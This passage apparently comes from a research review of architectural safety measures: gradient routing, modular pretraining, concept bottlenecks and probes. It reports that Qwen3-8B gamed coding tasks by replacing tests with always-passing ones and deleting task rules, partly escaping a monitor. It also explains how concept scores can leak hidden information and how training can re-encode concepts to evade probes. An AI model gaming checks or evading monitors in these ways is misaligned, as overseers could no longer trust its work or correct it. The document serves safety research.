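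REACT's response is also much shallower than rerouting. In 94% of the output pairs compared, adding the vector changed the next word of the reasoning from "I" to "the". When Zhang and colleagues changed only that word, without altering the activations, they got about 98% of the improvement. When they added the vector but forced the original word, the improvement disappeared. The intervention starts the model on reasoning that usually ends in a refusal, but nothing checks whether the model continues that way, whereas Zou and colleagues' probes read every token of the answer.

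The best point for detecting harm may also differ from the best point for intervening. Between the third and fifth tokens, a probe became better at predicting unsafe outputs, with its AUROC rising from 0.71 to 0.75, but the gain from adding a fixed vector fell from 49 to 27 percentage points. Designers would therefore have to test the intervention directly rather than assume it works best where detection is most accurate.

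Harm in long conversations has to be detected differently from harm in single prompts. In models without circuit breakers, Husieva and Alvarez found that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart by their activations as the conversations went on. Removing the earlier messages generally weakened the signal. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding, because the two studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the activations of the model's answers with those for single-turn examples, while Husieva and Alvarez read the activations on the user's side and derived their best directions from whole conversations. Directions derived from one kind of multi-turn attack worked less well on others. A trigger would therefore have to read the accumulated conversation at every turn, and its designers would need examples of several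 ways to lead a model gradually toward harm.

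## Can training confine a function to a chosen part of the network?

Representation rerouting changes weights in 21 layers at once, and its losses don't favour any part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that lets developers choose where a function is learned by controlling which weights learn from which examples.

### Masking the gradients

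Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. In gradient routing, developers multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. Weights learn nothing from an example where the mask is 0 and learn as usual where it is 1. The mask affects only learning, so every part of the network still helps make the prediction.

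Suppose a model's prediction is the sum of two weights, *a* + *b*, both weights start at 0, and the right answer for every text about virology is 1. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so deleting *b* leaves half the answer. If developers mask *a* on virology texts, *b* rises to 1 and *a* stays at 0. Deleting *b* then removes everything the model learned about virology.

Now suppose another virology text arrives without a label, so the developers don't know to mask a. The prediction is already 1, so the error is zero and neither weight changes. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once labelled examples have built a useful feature in one place, the feature also improves predictions on related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error to drive training to build it again elsewhere. If labelled and unlabelled texts alternate from the start, in small steps, b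 still ends at two thirds and a at one third. If the developers instead threw out the labelled texts, the model would learn the whole answer from the unlabelled ones.

Absorption works only if b takes part in the prediction. If b were switched off for the unlabelled text, the model would predict 0 and a would learn the answer. Cloud and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier design called DEMix, which runs only one subject's expert at a time, did badly in their tests. Unless every text on the unwanted subject was labelled, deleting that subject's expert improved the model's predictions on the subject. A safety gate that shuts a module off during training would have the same problem, because the rest of the network would learn to do the module's job.

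### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues first used gradient routing to remove knowledge, in three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons, with random weights, to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch, but on chosen words in the unwanted texts, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers. The rate can even be negative, which makes the original neurons worse at predicting those words.
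3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on the other texts to repair the damage.

Researchers tested routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. They tried to remove what the model learned from the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. To check that this knowledge was gone and not just hidden, they retrained the finished model on 64 of those stories. When some of the unwanted stories had no label, routing removed more of the knowledge than any of the alternatives, including training a new model without the labelled stories. When all of them were labelled, the new model was harder to retrain than the routed one. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of routed text.

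Experiments on two larger models showed that routing a few words can localise a broader subject. In the first model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, and changing that entry alone made the model write about California and other states.

In the second model, which had 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "RNA" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After short retraining on web text and then on two of the papers, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology papers and 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the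 0.18 increase. The neurons had therefore learned more than the routed tokens, but they were not reserved for virology.

### Selective gradient masking

In Cloud and colleagues' version, the mask blocks the error at a neuron's output, which also distorts what earlier layers learn. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masked the gradients of the weights themselves, in every layer. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

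| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as wanted | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |

The last row prepares the model for losing the reserved weights, because it practises without them.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. After deleting them, they retrained the model on a mixture that was half biology and counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology. A model treated with RMU, which corrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject, took 50 steps,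 or 13 million tokens.

This sevenfold difference shows that the method does much more than hide the knowledge, but it only matches strict filtering. A model trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles also took 350 steps. Some of the masked model's resistance to retraining may come from its being slightly worse in general. In the later stages, it was as easy to retrain as a less thoroughly filtered model of the same general quality.

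They also measured how much the remaining weights learn from unlabelled text. They trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject and a fifth of it unlabelled. The remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that number. This percentage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't be the whole explanation.

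### Modules that people can switch on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own module. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), turns each feed-forward block into a sum:

output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x)

E₁ is a large core that always runs, each other E is a small module for one subject, and every m is a switch set to 0 or 1. The layer has no router. Labels set the switches during training, and the operator sets them afterwards.

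When GRAM trains on a virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from every virology batch, and the rest of the model learns from each batch with a set probability, 0.5 in the main experiments, so GRAM doesn't fully confine virology to its module. On general text, the core and other shared weights always learn, and one time in five a randomly chosen module runs and learns too. This keeps the core working whether modules are on or off.

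Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios. A ratio of 1 means that a model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 means that it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In the first test, a model with 26 million weights had a module for each of four story topics. The researchers compared it with separate models trained on filtered data, with the unlearning method MaxEnt, and with LoRA, which trains a low-rank adapter for each topic on top of a model trained only on the other topics.

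| | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics are far from zero because most of what it takes to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English.

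The second test used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With modules switched off, this one model matched five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the compute to train. GRAM also resisted retraining on about half a million tokens per subject roughly as well as filtering did.

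The researchers then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the models were, the further removing the module left them behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, and the less of the lost performance retraining recovered. Even without the module, larger models still predicted text on those subjects better than smaller ones did. The researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

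With complete labels, LoRA did about as well as GRAM in these larger tests, but GRAM's modules could be combined. With all four on, the model predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with that combination. Turning each module on or off therefore gives 16 versions of one model. Adding several LoRA adapters together made the model's predictions worse in every subject.

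GRAM also worked better than filtering and LoRA when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half the labels from a 400-million-weight model and let every module run and learn on the unlabelled text. With the modules off, the compute ratio for the sensitive subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both other methods. They attribute the advantage to absorption but did not test that explanation. They also hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss disguised or unusual material.

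*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to much smaller units of training data. It gives each source its own fixed, random selection of neurons so that developers can remove single Wikipedia articles.

### Does modular training cost too much?

People have built modular networks for decades, but these have rarely replaced ordinary ones. Critics expect the same of gradient routing. When all weights train together, every task can use everything the network has learned. Separating the parts reduces that sharing, and companies competing on performance won't accept a worse model.

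In GRAM's story experiment, the general ratio of 0.94 means that the model performed as well as an ordinary one after 94% of its training. Much of the shortfall on sensitive subjects came from the training software, which mixed gradients meant for different modules. In a single run with 200 million weights, keeping the gradients separate raised the general ratio from 0.94 to 0.99 and the ratio for the subjects kept from 0.75 to 1.11. It had almost no effect on the removed subjects. Shilov and colleagues put the penalty of their own method at 5 to 6% of training compute.

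Stricter separation isolates the chosen topics better but lowers general performance. When Roland and colleagues never let the shared weights learn from the sensitive story topics, the general ratio was 0.90 and the ratio for removed topics was 0.69. When the shared weights always learned from them, the ratios were 0.97 and 0.89. The performance loss looks tolerable for a few narrow subjects making up 1% of the training text, but the loss for something as widespread as judging harm is unknown.

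All these figures measure how well models predict text. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

### From knowledge to behaviour

Deciding to refuse or to cheat is a behaviour, unlike knowing about viruses. Cloud and colleagues tested whether routing could localise a behaviour in a very small setting, where a network of about 273,000 weights moved an agent around a 5 × 5 grid. One square held a diamond and another a ghost, and the agent earned the same reward for reaching either. The researchers wanted it to seek only diamonds, but they could tell which one it had reached only if that square was under oversight, and the agent could see which squares were.

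The network had two experts and a gate, which produced a number g between 0 and 1:

output = g × diamond expert + (1 − g) × ghost expert

When the agent reached a diamond under oversight, training updated only the diamond expert and the gate, which learned to give that expert more weight. When the agent reached a ghost under oversight, training updated only the ghost expert and the gate in the same way. In all other cases, training updated the whole network. After training, the researchers fixed g at 1, which switched off the ghost expert.

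The agent then headed for diamonds even where nothing was under oversight. It did better than the alternatives with as little as 1% of squares under oversight, and at 5% it matched methods that had six times as much oversight. An agent penalised for reaching ghosts under oversight learned to avoid those ghosts but still went to nearby ones elsewhere. Both routing and the gate were necessary, because the experts didn't reliably specialise without routing, and their early specialisation faded when g was fixed at 0.5 during training. The separation wasn't perfect, because the agent still walked onto a ghost that lay on the shortest path to a diamond.

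Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, extended this to language models and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by violating the intent of a task. They froze a trained model and added two adapters to every layer, the first to keep and the second to delete. A monitor flagged some of the cheating. Flagged answers trained only the second adapter, at double strength, and all other answers trained both. Separate tasks that offered no chance to cheat trained only the first.

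In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target value and return its solution together with the code that tests it. The monitor caught the model only when it replaced the test with one that always passes. It did not catch the model when it swapped in an easier problem or deleted the rule that each number must be used once.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model to try cheating more consistently, after which it cheated on 4.7% of tasks. When they lowered the reward for flagged answers in the main training, the model stopped replacing the test and instead deleted the rule on about 26% of tasks. When they used two adapters without routing and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22% of tasks. With routing, it cheated on up to 38% of tasks while both adapters were on and on 1.6% after one was deleted. The share of problems it solved honestly also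 rose by about 16 percentage points compared with before the main training.

Absorption probably doesn't explain this success. The model already earned its reward by replacing the test, so training didn't push it to discover the cheats the monitor missed. In some experiments with a much smaller model, those cheats appeared throughout training, and deleting the adapter still removed most of them. But Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory tests they didn't find the clear difference in updates that Shilov and colleagues reported.

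They also trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of coding agents. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with routing cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model and about 80% for one trained without routing. Without that prompt, routing made little difference. They did only one training run for each method.

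The method still depends on a monitor that recognises some of the cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to avoid the need for labels by starting the adapters in different directions. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating.

### Does the decision have to pass through the module?

The successful experiments confined something unwanted to a module and then removed or disabled the module. An audited component, by contrast, has to stay in place, and the model must be unable to produce harmful output unless the component allows it.

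For dangerous knowledge, the two requirements are nearly the same. If only the virology module contains the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, whoever controls the module's switch controls whether the model can give that answer. The open paths through the residual stream matter much less, because the rest of the model has no dangerous knowledge to send along them. The arrangement also fails closed, because the model lacks the knowledge if the module is missing. Although each module in the 800-million-weight model has 49 million weights, an auditor would mainly need to understand the switch.

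But GRAM's operator sets the switch for a whole deployment. Setting it for each request would require a classifier to judge the request, and that classifier could make the same mistakes as any probe. The removal is also incomplete, and Shilov and colleagues expect that users could restore missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt.

Many harmful decisions need no special knowledge. A model that deletes a company's backups uses the same commands as one that tidies up old files. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability (the processing a behaviour requires) from a disposition (the processing that determines whether the behaviour occurs). They suspect that dispositions are easier to localise because the underlying skills can stay shared. However, if a disposition is deleted, other parts of the network have to process situations they never handled in training.

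Suppose developers routed all refusal training into one module, and the model stopped refusing when they deleted it. This would show that refusals depend on the module, but for the module to be a checkpoint, compliance must depend on it too. Gradient routing controls where a network stores what it learns, but its masks apply only during training. When the model runs, information can take any path the architecture allows.

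Ward and colleagues' results include behaviour that doesn't need the module. On a different set of programming problems, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B cheated 11.5% of the time before the main training. After that training, it cheated 39.6% of the time with both adapters and 9.9% after the deletion. The deleted adapter contained the cheating that training added, while the earlier tendency to cheat remained in the frozen weights.

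The grid experiment comes closer to a checkpoint because its network has no residual stream around the two experts, so every action depends on the weighted sum of their outputs. But the researchers set the gate by hand for the final test, which showed that people could steer the agent but not that its own gate would choose safely. The gate was itself a network that read the whole grid.

In a direct experiment, researchers would route a language model's decision to refuse or comply into a chosen component and keep that component in the model. They would first swap the component's activations between harmful and harmless requests and check that the model then refuses the harmless ones and answers the harmful ones. Next, they would hold the component at "refuse", or remove it, while attackers searched for prompts that still produce harmful answers, including answers involving kinds of harm that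 were not labeled in training. Finally, they would hold the component at "refuse" and fine-tune all the other weights to make the model comply. As a control, they would do the same to a randomly chosen part of the model of equal size.

None of these studies did this. A component that only triggers refusals would find the fine-tuning especially hard to withstand, because the rest of the model would still contain everything needed for the harmful answer. If the component's approval instead switched on a module like GRAM's, fine-tuning would also have to teach the model the missing knowledge.

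## Can a bottleneck force the decision through readable variables?

Gradient routing leaves every path open when the model runs, whereas a concept bottleneck model closes paths by design. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns the input into scores for a list of concepts that people have named, and the second part computes the output from those scores alone:

input → concept scores → output

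Koh and colleagues set out the modern version in 2020. A standard test uses photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as black wings. The encoder predicts the attributes, and the second part predicts the species from them. If the model names the wrong species because it missed the black wings, a person can correct that score and have the second part recompute its answer. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

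For a safety decision, the concepts might be "asks how to build a weapon" or "cannot be undone", and the output would be to refuse or comply. The decision would have to pass through the concept scores, which people could read. Reading them may not be enough to understand the decision if the scores also contain information about something other than their concepts.

### Leakage

Developers can train the two parts separately, each on the true concept labels, or train them together with a combined loss:

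total loss = λ × concept loss + task loss

Joint training usually gives better answers, partly because the encoder can lower the task loss by putting extra information into the concept scores. This is leakage. To define it, let C be the true concept, Ĉ the model's score for it, and Y the right answer. The mutual information I(C;Y) is the average number of bits of uncertainty about Y that knowing C removes. A score leaks if

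I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

In plain words, the score reveals more about the answer than the concept itself could.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained small models on a task where the answer is yes if either of two concepts is true. If the concepts are independent and each is true half the time, there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and knowing the first concept removes 0.31 of them. If the model's score for the first concept predicts the answer perfectly, it carries all 0.81 bits, so the extra 0.5 bits are leakage. Parisini and colleagues divide the leakage by the total uncertainty to get their concepts-task leakage score, which is 0.62 here. Their second score measures how much more the learned concepts reveal about one another than the true concepts do.

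Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy. Parisini and colleagues compared two models, trained on images of simple shapes, that both predicted essentially every concept and every answer correctly. They then replaced the predicted scores with the true concept values, which should have made no difference. One model did as well as a model whose second part had been trained on true concepts. The other, trained with a smaller λ, did 67 percentage points worse than such a model, because its second part had learned to use information in the scores other than the concepts.

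In models with continuous scores, raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and above a λ of about 10 these models often learned the task badly. Leakage was close to zero only in models that passed on a yes or no for each concept and whose two parts were trained separately.

The form of the score limits how much information can leak through it. A yes-or-no flag carries at most one bit per use. A score stored as a 16-bit number can carry up to 16 bits, although its label accounts for only one of them. An auditor would read both 0.91 and 0.92 as "yes", but the second part of the network can treat them differently. A flag that the model emits at each of 1,000 tokens can carry up to 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of plain text. These are upper limits, and a model will approach them only if training rewards it. A low limit also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, since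 a one-bit flag labelled "harmful" might track whether the prompt mentions chemistry.

Information can also bypass the scores, because some designs give the second part a set of unlabelled activations alongside the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) counts these side channels as leakage too, but they need a different remedy. Rounding every score to yes or no limits what a 16-bit score can carry but leaves a side channel open, so a design with both problems needs both fixes. In an audited component, a side channel would let information bypass the audit, whereas leakage inside the scores would make the component misleading to read.

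### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, penalises any part of a concept's score that the concept label can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the target score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty is proportional to the squared distance from the target. If the concept is present and the score is 3.4, the squared distance is 0.16. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, which would mostly obscure a message hidden in the extra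 0.4.

Fixed targets also make interventions better defined. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, there is no obvious number to enter when changing a concept to "yes", so engineers typically use the 95th percentile of observed scores. In the minimal version, they can enter 3. But the penalty competes with the task loss, so it discourages leakage without ruling it out. Rounding to yes or no prevents the model from encoding extra information in the decimals, although joint training could still turn unusual combinations of flags into a code.

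Espinosa Zarlenga objects to eliminating leakage. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model limited to the listed concepts can't make up for what is missing. For example, it can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody listed scales. He proposes allowing "benign" leakage, in which the information about each concept stays in a known place where people can change it, while other activations supply what the list lacks. To encourage this, he adds a second task loss, computed with every concept set to its true value.

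He tested the idea on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the species correctly, and a model with 500 additional unlabelled activations identified 73.3%. The larger model predicted the concepts about as well as the strict one and seemed to use them in a similar way. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the additional loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

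This trade-off is good for identifying birds, but a safety component has to meet a stricter standard. After people corrected several of its concepts, the model with the side channel outperformed the strict model with all 22 correct, so it must have been using information that the concepts don't contain. In a safety system, the same channel could carry whatever information makes the model more likely to comply.

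A response to interventions also doesn't show that a bottleneck exists. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga applied the additional loss to 22 neurons of an ordinary network, without any concept loss and with other paths open around them. Intervening on those neurons still improved the network's answers. The neurons therefore influenced the answers, but the network could make its decision without them. He accepts that leakage may raise safety concerns, such as reliance on accidental patterns in the training data, but considers these general problems of neural networks and doesn't try to refute them.

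### Steerling-8B

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took the idea to a much larger scale with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in, not necessarily from left to right. A concept module between the last transformer layer and the unembedding splits the final vector h at each position into three parts:

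h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts, which range from broad subjects to tones of voice. An automated system labelled the training text with these concepts in advance. The second part, u, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual term, ε, is the remainder, h − k − u.

Suppose h is (3, 4), k is (2, 1) and u is (0.5, 2). The residual term is then (0.5, 1). If a token's row in the unembedding is (1, 1), its score is 7, of which 3 comes from known concepts, 2.5 from unknown concepts and 1.5 from the residual term. This breakdown is exact because the unembedding only multiplies and adds.

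However, the three parts add up to h whatever k and u are, so when the finished model runs normally, the unembedding receives the same vector as it would without the module. The module breaks the last step down exactly but does not restrict what passes through it. The pressure to use concepts comes from training, which randomly drops parts of the residual term and trains the unknown concepts to match whatever the labelled ones leave out.

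By Madsen and colleagues' measure, concepts accounted for 89% of the score magnitude after instruction training. This figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output people can read by name.

To limit leakage into the known concepts, they replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, always at first and then half the time for the rest of the main training run. When they phased the replacement out completely in a smaller experiment, general performance stayed the same, but an automated judge rated the match between concept vectors and their names at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. As with the models trained on shapes, measuring general performance would not have revealed that the labels had become less accurate.

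Later training can also make the parts less distinct. A measure of statistical overlap between known and unknown concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training, even though that training penalized overlap.

### What the concepts cost

The concept module has 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, or roughly 320 million. Its size grows in proportion to the length of the model's vectors, while the transformer's size grows with the square of that length and with the number of layers. With the same list of concepts, the module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's weights.

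To measure how much the module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and diffusion language models of many sizes, each with and without it. They conclude that the module shifts the relation between compute and performance by a small, fixed amount, so the drop in performance doesn't grow with scale. From the smaller concept models, they predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

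The prediction is reasonably close, but Steerling-8B used almost 250 times the compute of the largest of those smaller models, and its developers compared it with other developers' models rather than with an otherwise identical model without the module. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. This comparison can't isolate the module's effect because the models also differ in training data and compute.

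The scaling result applies to models that keep the residual term. In a separate experiment on a model with about 1.5 billion weights, Madsen and colleagues removed the term, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. The model's loss was higher from the start and stayed higher than that of the model that kept the term. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, its accuracy levelled off at around 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the model with the term. Random guessing among the four options scores 0.25, so removing the term eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues didn't know how these gaps would change in larger models, so they kept the residual term in Steerling-8B.

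This is the most direct evidence here of how much a language model loses when all its output is forced through concepts, and it probably understates the loss from forcing it through readable ones. The model without the residual term still had three unknown concepts for every known one. An auditor could see that an unknown concept had raised a word's score, but would have to work out afterwards what that concept meant. A model limited to known concepts would have to do without the unknown ones as well as the residual term.

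Even the named concepts leave a lot of room for leakage. Steerling-8B uses up to 32 of them at each position. The choice of which 32 could carry about 364 bits, and how strongly each one is active could carry more. Specifying one of the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary takes only 17 bits.

The module also covers only the last step of the computation, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. To suppress a concept, their method pushes the activations in several layers away from it and lowers the scores of associated tokens, rather than relying on deleting the concept's term from the sum. An auditor who deleted only the term for a dangerous concept would have to check whether the unknown concepts or the residual term still carried the same information.

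### A bottleneck for safety decisions alone

A bottleneck that carries only the safety decision should reduce fluency much less than one that carries all of the model's language, because the decision contains far less information. Choosing each token takes up to 17 bits, while choosing whether to answer a request takes one. The rest of the model could keep its residual stream and write as well as before. A separate gate, computed only from labelled flags, would determine whether the text reached the user.

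Suppose the gate reads 20 yes-or-no flags. The flags have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, so a computer could list the gate's decision for each one, and an auditor could verify the rule completely. If developers trained each flag only on its own label, and never on the final decision, training would not reward the model for encoding extra information in the flags.

The gate could also check the answer at every token without creating a channel of 1,000 bits. If it can only stop the answer for good, a 1,000-token answer has 1,001 possible outcomes, or about 10 bits, because the gate stops it at one of the tokens or not at all. The channel would carry 1,000 bits only if other parts of the model could read the flags and continue. Those parts must also have no other way to send the text. AuditPlan's written labels resemble such flags, but the model can ignore the plan unless a program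 enforces it.

The main drawback of a strict bottleneck would be more wrong decisions. With only 22 concepts, the strict bird model misidentified more than half of the species, and a gate with a short list of harms would miss any harm that its flags don't describe. Blocking every request that the flags can't clearly classify would catch more of these harms, but it would also increase over-refusal. Adding unlabelled inputs would make the gate more accurate, but the decision would no longer depend only on readable variables. None of these researchers measured how much accuracy a strict bottleneck loses on safety decisions. They could do so by comparing a gate limited to labelled flags with an unrestricted classifier that reads the same activations, at the same rate of over-refusal.

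Like a probe, the gate would still depend on the large network that sets the flags. If a disguised request left the weapon flag at "no", the gate would correctly apply its rule to a false description. Later training could also lead the network to circumvent the gate, and the flags would then no longer match their labels.

A narrow gate can cover some decisions more fully than others. It suits a command to delete backups, because software can block the command until the flags permit it. A gate could catch a false report about test results if one flag recorded that the tests had failed and another recorded that the model reported success, but developers would need similar flags for every fact the model might misstate. A bottleneck that covered honesty in general would have to carry most of the content of the model's writing, which would make it nearly as demanding as a bottleneck for all language.

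## Does end-to-end training find a way around the component?

Most of the proposed components share the network with other paths to the output, and end-to-end training adjusts all the paths together to lower a single loss. A right answer lowers that loss regardless of which path produces it. A calculation with two paths shows how an audited gate can keep a substantial weight without ever changing the decision.

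Suppose the right response to each request is either +1 (refuse) or −1 (comply). The gate's output, g, is right for 90% of requests. The rest of the network supplies a bypass, u, which is right for 95%, and the two make their mistakes independently. The model computes

output = a·g + b·u

and refuses if the result is positive. Training chooses a and b to minimise the average squared distance between the output and the right response. Multiplying g by the right response gives +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, an average of 0.8. The corresponding average for u is 0.9, and the product of g and u averages 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best weights therefore satisfy these two equations:

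a + 0.72b = 0.8

0.72a + b = 0.9

The solution is a ≈ 0.32 for the gate and b ≈ 0.67 for the bypass. Because the bypass has the larger weight, the output always has the same sign as u, even when the gate and the bypass disagree. The gate changes only the output's magnitude, so the model would make exactly the same decisions without it. An auditor could easily miss this, because the gate has about a third of the total weight and lowers the loss from 0.19 with the bypass alone to 0.14 with both. In a real network, where the values are graded, a gate could still change the decision when the bypass is nearly neutral.

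Training favors the bypass because it is more accurate, as it often will be in practice, since it can draw on the whole network while the gate has to stay small enough to audit. Starting without a bypass doesn't help if training can add one. When b is 0 and a is 0.8, the best value for the gate alone, the product of the remaining error and u averages 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.324, which is positive, so the next training step raises b. If the gate were always right, there would be no remaining error and b would stay at 0, much as absorption works in gradient routing.

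Designers can prevent this outcome by setting the decision rule themselves instead of leaving it to training. If they fix b at 0, the gate alone determines whether the model complies, but the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. They can instead have the model comply only when g and u both indicate that it should. A harmful request then gets through only if both are wrong, which happens 0.5% of the time, but the model refuses 14.5% of harmless requests. If half of all requests are harmful, the overall error rate is 7.5%. Training for accuracy alone would never lead to that rule over following the bypass, which has an error rate of 5%.

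### Modules that don't specialise

In the two-path example, the weights with the lowest loss route every decision through the bypass. Training can also fail to give a module its intended job even when doing so would lower the loss. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 small networks on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 rules each. Every example was labeled with the rule that applied. For instance, the right answer for the input (1, 2) would be 3 under an addition rule and 2 under a multiplication rule.

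The modular networks had as many modules as rules and computed a weighted sum of the modules' answers. Networks whose weights the researchers set by hand, so that each rule had its own module, usually did best, especially when there were many rules. Networks that learned the weights beat undivided networks only narrowly. Some of their modules went almost unused while others covered several rules, and this imbalance grew with the number of rules. In one version, the weights could depend only on the label, which was exactly the information needed to pick the right module. This helped a little, but training still didn't produce a one-to-one match between modules and rules.

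So even if a safety module has the right input and enough capacity, training might still give its job to other modules. However, these networks were tiny by current standards, and the researchers used generic training settings rather than tuned ones.

Better training methods can keep all the modules in use. Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, sampled several choices of module for each example, kept the best one found so far, and then trained the modules and the selector on those choices for many steps. Their networks used every module without a load-balancing loss. In a small language model, though, the modules specialised in things like numerals and the beginnings of sentences because that division was useful in training, without anyone having assigned it.

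### How a concept moves away from a probe

A probe that halts the output through outside software doesn't have to compete with the rest of the network for influence, but training can still circumvent it by changing the activations it reads. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, studies how this happens. The researchers deliberately train models against probes, using the probes' readings to discourage unwanted behaviour. This puts direct pressure on the probes, so it is a good test of whether an audited component could survive training that includes it.

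They start with a small linear network. An encoder turns the input into activations, a filter removes the direction that carries an unwanted concept, and a final layer predicts the answer. If training continues with the filter fixed, the old encoding stays where it was, and the encoder starts writing the concept along directions that the final layer already reads for other purposes. At first, the new encoding grows at a rate proportional to

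strength of the final layer's remaining weights × usefulness of the concept for the task

The second factor is the correlation between the remaining error and the concept, which also revived the bypass in the two-path example. In a network with a residual stream, every block before the filter receives this training signal, so any of them can rebuild the concept.

The researchers then looked for circumvention in image classifiers. In the training photographs, every water bird appeared against water and every land bird against land, so a classifier could succeed by using the background. They penalised the classifier for relying on the direction in its activations that represented the background, and found that the original background probe could fail in three ways.

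The concept can move to another direction, which is called re-encoding. When the penalty applied to one fixed direction, the classifier stopped relying on that direction, but the background information moved elsewhere in the same layer.

The layer can also stop representing the concept, because some penalties depend on how strongly the concept appears in the activations and the encoder can lower them by leaving it out. In a bird classifier trained with such a penalty, even a new nonlinear probe couldn't detect the image background in the final layer. Losing the background is harmless when classifying birds, but a safety component can't assess harm if the layer it reads no longer represents it.

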